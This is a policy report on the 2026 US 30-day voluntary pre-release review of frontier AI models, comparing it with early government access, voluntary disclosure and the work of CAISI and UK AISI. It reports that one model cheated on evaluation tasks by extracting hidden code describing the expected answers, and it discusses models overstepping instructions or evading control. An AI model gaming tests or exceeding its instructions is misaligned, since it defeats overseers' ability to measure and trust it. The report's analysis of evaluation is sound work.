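# The limits of 30-day pre-release review, voluntary disclosure and early government access in governing frontier AI

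## What are pre-release review, voluntary disclosure and early government access?

Pre-release review, voluntary disclosure and early government access are three ways for people outside an AI company to learn about a new model before the public can use it, or at about the same time. In a pre-release review, someone other than the developer tests a finished or nearly finished model before its release. In voluntary disclosure, the developer publishes or shares information that no law requires it to give. Early government access means that government agencies can use the model before the public, or before the developer's other outside partners. This report is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, such as those in OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude series.

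In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 combined pre-release review, voluntary disclosure and early government access. It set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release.

### The life of a model

A frontier model begins as a training run. For weeks or months, the developer's computers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model predicts text well. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools. Long before anyone outside the company can try the model, staff often start using a promising version to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. This use, called internal deployment, usually continues through all the later stages.

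Testing overlaps with training. The developer's own teams measure what the model can do and try to provoke harmful behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming. Outside testers may join them towards the end. Some models then go to a few selected partners as a preview before public release. Developers release models to the public through an app, through a paid interface for programmers (an API) or, for an open-weight model, as a file of parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

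After a model's release, the developer updates it, changes the filters around it and connects it to new tools. Other companies build it into their own products, where it works with data and permissions that the developer may never have tested. Rob van der Veer, who founded an AI security project at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, advised those companies to test the models but "design the system as if the model can still fail", in an email quoted in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026).

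Pre-release review takes place between the end of training and public release. Early government access comes at the preview or just before it. Voluntary disclosure can happen at any time but is most common around release day, when developers usually publish a system card, a document describing the model's tests and known limits. All three mostly leave out training, internal deployment, updates and use in other companies' products, although some testing agreements allow access after release.

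### Who sees what, when, and with what power

The tools differ in what outsiders see, when they see it and what they can do about it. The table includes licensing for contrast.

| | Who sees what | When | Power to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | Outside testers run the model themselves | Before release | They advise; the developer decides |
| Voluntary disclosure | The public or an agency reads what the developer chose to write | Mostly at release | Publicity and persuasion |
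| Early government access | Agencies use the model in their own work | Before the public or other partners | They can protect their own systems, but cannot change the model |
| Licensing | A regulator sees what the law tells the applicant to submit | Before release | Release is illegal without approval |

Review and early access are easy to confuse because both can use the same connection to the same model. A tester wants to know whether the model is dangerous, whereas an agency with early access may simply want to use it. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the company still restricted who could have it. An agency may learn a good deal about a model from such use, but it is not a safety review.

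The distinction between review and licensing matters more, because officials have blurred it. Under licensing, a developer needs permission to release a model, just as a drug manufacturer in the United States has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, made that comparison in May 2026, when he told Fox Business that the administration was studying a process in which models would be released after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The order issued the following month did not establish licensing. In a voluntary review, the developer can release the model whatever the testers find, even if they have not finished testing.

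The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, takes a middle position and would license auditors instead of models. Frontier companies would have to have a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A government can also block models without a licensing law, as the US Commerce Department did in 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Those controls were not part of the review arrangements, and by Transformer's account the government's own testers had little part in the decision.

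### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. Its tendencies are what it does while working, including things nobody asked for. Its safeguards are the measures that stop users from getting harmful help, such as trained refusals or a filter on its answers.

In a capability evaluation for hacking, the tester gives the model a program with a hidden flaw, good tools and many attempts, and records whether it breaks in. To study tendencies, the tester gives it an ordinary job, such as repairing software, and watches whether it breaks into a neighbouring system because that is quicker. To test safeguards, the tester poses as a criminal customer, asks for an attack and tries one trick after another to get past the refusal. A model could pass the safeguard test and fail the tendency test, because a filter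 against malicious users does little to stop a model from overstepping while it works for an honest one.

Testing a model's capabilities and testing its safeguards can require different versions of the model. A model that refuses to attempt a dangerous task looks less capable than it is, so testers measuring capability prefer a version without refusals. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. This access is a point in favour of a cooperative arrangement. But results from these models do not show how well the public version's safeguards will hold, so testers also need the version that customers will get.

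US policy has mostly concentrated on capability. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) singled out models that showed, or that someone could easily modify to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Such tasks included helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated hacking, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The order also covered tendencies through its definition of red-teaming, which included the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors".

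The government's testers currently have a narrower remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. The testers take some interest in how models behave, and their research blog has covered cheating by AI agents during evaluations, but their listed duties don't explicitly include examining the tendencies of American models.

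### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 agreements

The current arrangements go back to July 2023, when several leading companies made the commitments recorded in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have internal and external testers red-team their models, to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, to protect unreleased weights against theft, and to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limitations. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group of signatories that September.

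Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. The promises on testing and reporting were also tied to major public releases, so they did not cover a model that a company kept for its own staff. Only the promise to protect model weights clearly applied before release. The document did not provide for anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises. The Biden administration described the promises as a first step towards binding obligations.

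On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law on national defence supplies, to make companies report on their most powerful models. Companies were to report, on an ongoing basis, their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

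This duty applied from the planning of a training run, much earlier than the commitments had. Companies had to report but did not need approval to release, so it was still not a licence. The Biden administration proposed a rule for these reports but never finalised it, as the advocacy group ARI noted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reported that the requirement to submit safety test results ended the same day.

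In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, signed voluntary memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these provided for access to major new models before and after public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted the institute's focus towards national security risks and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

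In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials in Washington. According to the think tank IFP, the government was unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model, although the National Security Agency reportedly did. "Government access" can therefore mean access for some agencies but not others.

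The administration took office opposing AI oversight but later moved towards it. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release and assessment afterwards, and allow for work in classified settings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, described the change to Goldman as "a 180" and worried that evaluations would become a political tool.

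### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Most writing about the office uses the older name.

The federal AI security center tests models by agreement and has no power to stop a release. Transformer reports that neither companies nor other federal agencies are legally obliged to heed its findings. In June 2026 it had no statute of its own, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had just advanced a bill to put it into law. The center still has a high technical reputation, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once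 led alignment work on OpenAI's models.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's description also includes assessments after release and other research, so the figure is not a count of pre-release reviews alone.

The British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also lacks direct regulatory powers. It has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's ratio is lower because it uses a figure of about $15 million for CAISI, which includes part of a federal loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

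UK AISI's findings are also more visible than CAISI's. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because developers write those documents and CAISI may report its findings privately. UK AISI has close ties to the rest of the UK government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

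CAISI's position has been unsettled. The administration removed one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in as director. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027, so the halt was not total.

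In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that closer political control could lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

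## What does the US 30-day review provide for?

Most of Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) deals with protecting government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities from hackers who use AI. The review comes from Section 3, which gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark for determining which models are "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to them.

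The order refers only to assessing models' cyber capabilities and giving the government access, and it never uses the words "review" or "test". Its clauses are closer to early government access, to give defenders of important computer systems a head start, than to a safety review.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Under Section 3(a), the agencies must develop and maintain a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model is covered. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. CAISI is not named, although the agencies must consult the head of its parent body, NIST.

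The benchmark covers only hacking and related skills, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would fall below the threshold. The benchmark also has no pass mark, so a high score brings a model into the framework but does not count as a failure. Because the threshold is secret, a developer may not know in advance whether a model will meet it. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for its risk tiers.

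The same clause gives the final decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. Cooley reads the clause as covering decisions about individual models.

The practical case for choosing the NSA is that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills found in parts of the national security establishment, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. But Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called so much discretion a "dangerous precedent" in an interview for *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). He feared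 that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. The order offers no appeal against a designation, and under Section 5 it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Under Section 3(b), the framework should let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It should also let them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Developers should also be able to work with the government to choose those partners, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

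Joint selection gives officials a say in choosing a company's first customers. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, counted it among the parts of the order that industry disliked. The order does not specify what happens if the company and the government disagree about a partner.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 can be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit is narrow because it applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Mythos and Fable.

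Section 3 attaches no consequence to a bad result. If officials found that a model could break into the control systems of power stations, the section would not require the developer to delay the release, change the model or restrict its customers. Officials would not have to tell the developer, Congress or the public what they had found, since they share assessments only "as appropriate".

Many voters want more than this. Kahn reports that in a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on the issue, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

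The lack of consequences is easier to defend if the review is meant to give agencies a head start, because an agency can repair flaws in its own software without changing the model. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes the 30 days as a period for officials to find and address vulnerabilities before the public gets the model. On the day of the signing, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". It thought such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. However, a head start is of little use against dangers that a software patch cannot fix, such as a model that oversteps its instructions while working for an honest user.

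The order may also have changed less than the publicity suggested. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the order largely brings more agencies into the practice behind CAISI's testing agreements.

### Thirty days before what?

The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", which comes before public release. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Many accounts, including those by WIRED and O'Brien, instead describe the 30 days as falling before public release.

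Suppose a developer plans to release a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, the government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest, three months before the public release. The government would be the only party outside the company with access for at most the first 30 days. The order does not specify whether the government keeps its access while the banks and software companies are using the model.

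If a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model directly to the public, the order gives no date to count back from. The developer and the government would presumably count back from the public release. The phrase "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered access for only two days would still comply with the wording.

### How 90 days became 30

The May 2026 draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, allowed up to 90 days for review. It was otherwise nearly the same as the signed order, including the clause against mandatory licensing. The only other notable difference BGR found was that the signed order added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

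The government reportedly wanted 90 days mostly for defensive reasons. According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, the longer period would give the Pentagon time to examine models with strong hacking abilities, secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws. The warnings need the most time because those organisations then have to make their own repairs.

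Some companies wanted a much shorter period, such as 14 days, two people told CNN's Gold and Holmes (*White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I*). CNN did not name the companies. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting. A company could support vetting and still want it to be quick.

The objections to 90 days were partly commercial. Frontier developers release models often, and a developer could lose its lead over a competitor during a three-month wait. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) also reports concern that the window could prevent companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing. That would matter to UK AISI, which depends on such access.

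David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as the president's AI adviser, told Trump that voluntary vetting could become licensing in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop AI models, also called Trump. On 21 May, hours before the planned signing ceremony, Trump postponed it and told reporters that the order could get in the way of the US lead over China.

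The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the proposal with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. WIRED reported that executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration it could not put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Officials worked on the text over a weekend. Trump approved it on Monday 1 June, after deciding there was enough industry support for a 30-day window, and signed it the next day.

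CSIS thinks the 30-day period was probably a compromise between officials worried about national security and others more sympathetic to the industry. This fits the published accounts, which describe a negotiation over delay and burden and mention no estimate of how long it takes to test a model. The outcome seems to have depended little on what testers could learn with another 60 days.

The shorter window did not answer Sacks's main objection either, because a future president could make a 30-day voluntary process compulsory about as easily as a 90-day one. Cooksey concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

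### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August 2026, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

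Almost everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people familiar with these discussions, so this account may be incomplete. In Axios' *Scoop*, several of them said that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model (one that the developer does not let others download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

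The order uses a cyber benchmark and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework seems narrower because it leaves out open models, but it could also be broader, since its term "national security risks" might include biological weapons as well as hacking.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the review exempts open models. Strong open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore fall outside it, although a voluntary American framework would have had little influence over those companies. Some American companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. Others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

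During the review, the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log in detail who used them. This would protect the developer's property and make it harder for an insider to steal or misuse a powerful model. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", but did not make clear whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's staff, in which case the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month. It could equally mean government employees, which would fit the order better because the order lists insider risk among the conditions for government access.

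Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Results from a nearly finished model are more likely to hold for the version that customers get. But the government then sees the model late, when the developer's staff may already have used it for months and there is little time to fix problems before release.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites Politico, they asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. If the framework allows such tests on the public, some people could use a version of a model before the government has finished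 reviewing it.

Officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the review, and no single agency will run it. In mid-August the White House was still settling what NIST and CISA would do. Several agencies can bring more expertise than one, but sharing the work makes it harder to know who is responsible for a conclusion. During the drafting, the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead on model evaluation, while the intelligence agencies wanted responsibility for it, according to a Washington Post story that Kahn cites.

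### What the order leaves undefined

The order leaves several practical questions open, and the reported details of the framework do not answer them:

- whether the 30 days start when the government first gets access, when the NSA designates the model, or when officials receive a nearly final version
- whether a substantial change to the model during the review restarts the clock
- whether the developer or the government chooses the length of a review within the 30-day limit
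- whether the government can ask for more time, and whether the developer should wait, if officials have not finished by the last day
- whether the government must give the developer its findings, and in what form
- whether foreign governments can be trusted partners

The start date alone could make a large difference. If designation took three weeks, a clock that started at first access would leave officials nine days to study the model after classing it as covered, while one that started at designation would leave them the full 30. Because the order is voluntary, a developer could agree to more time or refuse it, and the release decisions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 would show how freely companies could choose.

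### Secrecy and the lawsuit

The order requires a classified benchmark, but it neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports, citing three people, that the administration decided to show the details only to participating companies. An official said the White House did not have to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

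Critics with very different views of regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of heavy regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan objects that large companies have read the rules while smaller competitors have to guess what they are.

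There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A published benchmark could reveal what the government knows about hacking techniques, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. These reasons apply much less to procedural rules, such as when the 30-day period starts or whether a company must wait for the results.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued in federal court in Washington on 1 September and sought a preliminary injunction. The group describes the framework as part of a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

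*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) makes the group's case more strongly and argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order does not grant that power, and the group had not seen the framework. But because the framework is secret, the administration cannot easily show that the claim is wrong.

In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. In a 30 October letter, the Office of the National Cyber Director said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

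Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The government withheld this document on several grounds, including national security, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August about unclassified material. For the framework's legal basis, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May that includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers, and withheld that too.

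The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so the government was clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. This suggests that, in practice, joint selection means developers propose their customers and officials approve them.

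The six companies that signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September made separate promises about independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The August framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). No leaked copy or announced amendment had come to light by 6 November, when Bot Mutiny reported finding no court ruling on whether the government may keep the text secret.

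## What can testers establish in 30 days?

The tests that US officials run under Executive Order 14409 are secret, but other organisations have described similar work. The most useful accounts come from UK AISI and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks by themselves. These accounts suggest that 30 days is enough to run a large set of existing tests, and often enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. It is not enough to build difficult new tests or to study how people use a model over many weeks. Testing cannot prove that a model is unable to do something, however long it lasts.

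### The steps of a review

A review starts with an agreement between the developer and the tester on which versions of the model the tester will get, who may use them, how to protect the developer's secrets and what the tester may publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary. A standing agreement, like those CAISI has with several developers, saves time. Without one, negotiations could use up a good part of the 30 days.

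The tester then connects the model to its test systems. A language model only produces text, so it needs a program, called a harness, that passes it the task, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. A model may do badly in an unfamiliar harness for reasons that have little to do with its ability. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness, presumably to reduce this problem.

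Testers next try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, add tools, let the model try several times or train it further on similar problems. They also set a limit on how much text the model may read and write, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that UK AISI's February 2026 estimate of models' hacking ability assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. A higher limit might have produced a higher estimate for the same models. Testers can always try something else, so they usually stop because they run out of time or money.

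The quickest tests are sets of short problems that a computer can mark. For hacking, many of these are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each exercise covers only one skill, though, and once a model gets full marks, the test can't measure how much further its ability goes. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench.

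Long agent tasks take more work to run and to mark. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considered neither figure reliable. Testers have to go through long records of the model's work to catch cheating, so a few extra days can make a real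 difference.

Tests on simulated company networks come closer to a real attack. Taking over UK AISI's network "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps, starting with exploring the network, and UK AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. GPT-5.5 was the second. However, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences.

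Testers also attack the safeguards of the public version. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky, so the true chance could be much higher or lower.

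Finally, the testers write a report. It may go only to the developer and the government, and the public often learns of the findings through the developer's system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. If the report must be ready before release, testers with 30 days of access have well under 30 days to test.

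### What each kind of access allows

What testers can conclude depends on what the developer lets them see, as well as on how long they have.

| Access | What testers can conclude | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, as a customer | How the public version responds to the requests they try, and which jailbreaks work on it | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Safeguards removed | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How well the public version's safeguards hold |
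| Visible reasoning (the text a model writes while it works on a problem) | How the model seems to have reached an answer, including some cheating that the answer hides | Whether the model left something out of its reasoning |
| Model parameters | What further training could bring out, and some of what happens inside the model | How the company uses and protects the model |
| Company records and staff | How the developer trained, tested and used the model, and which problems it already knows about | Whether the records and answers are complete |

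METR had most of these for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's practices. METR does not list the parameters among what it received, so it probably could not retrain the model to see whether it could do more.

Developers have good reason to guard the parameters closely, because anyone who copies them has the model. If the US government does keep models in its own high-security environments, its testers might have more direct access to the parameters than METR had. The published accounts do not show whether this happens.

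Better access can partly make up for a short review period. Testers who can read the model's reasoning may quickly notice that it has found the answer key to a test, which they might otherwise need days to work out from its scores. Staff who have used the model internally for months can tell testers where to look first.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a test network, testers know it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, they know only that they could not get it to succeed with the time, tools and budget they had. Someone else might manage it with a better harness or ten times as many attempts.

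GPT-6 Astra's results show how easily a reader could mistake a model's failure on some tests for the limit of its abilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded on 39% of "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware but solved none of the "Elite" ones. The difficulty labels are a rough guide at best, because the model did worse on "Medium" challenges (30%) than on "Hard" ones. It also solved UK AISI's hardest simulated network every time it completed a run.

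A model's failure on a test also applies only to the version tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that no model had solved Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, until a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, though with so few attempts that rise could easily be chance.

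OpenAI has dealt with this problem by acting before it had proof. Its highest level of hacking risk, "Critical", covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. If it had waited for proof, it would have kept the model at the lower "High" level for longer. But a company that acts early may restrict a model that is less dangerous than it fears.

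A model's failure at a task is still evidence of its limits, and the evidence is stronger when testers know the task is possible, have tried hard to get the model to succeed and record how far it got. A model that completes an average of 22 out of 32 steps, for example, may be close to full success. Testers also need to check successes, because a model may have cheated or benefited from a mistake in the test.

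### UK AISI's result on Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Earlier networks contained a weak route for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (UK AISI, 2026) says the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a way in by themselves.

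GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that successful runs had a median time and cost of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

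Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence of ability. If the runs were independent, the true success rate under these conditions would very likely be above 78%. But the conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. So the result does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

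Because nobody had planted a route into the network, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone could have meant either that the model was not good enough or that the network was secure. Once the newer models got in, it became much more likely that the older one had missed a way in, although the setup error leaves some doubt. A government that had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol might have been too reassured by the result.

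The timing of tests and the publication of their results also matter to a 30-day review. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, around the time of the launch, and UK AISI published its results two weeks later. For GPT-6 Astra, whose system card is dated 3 September, the gap between the system card and UK AISI's results was almost three months. UK AISI may have told OpenAI what it found before GPT-6.2 Astra launched, and OpenAI rated the model "Critical" at launch. But most organisations with networks to defend could not have known about the result until December. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged them that month to revisit their risk assessments.

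UK AISI could finish the testing in four days because it had already spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. It must also have run some attempts in parallel, since the 12 runs total more than 120 hours and four days is only 96. A 30-day window works well for a tester who already has such a test, but much less well for one who has to build it first.

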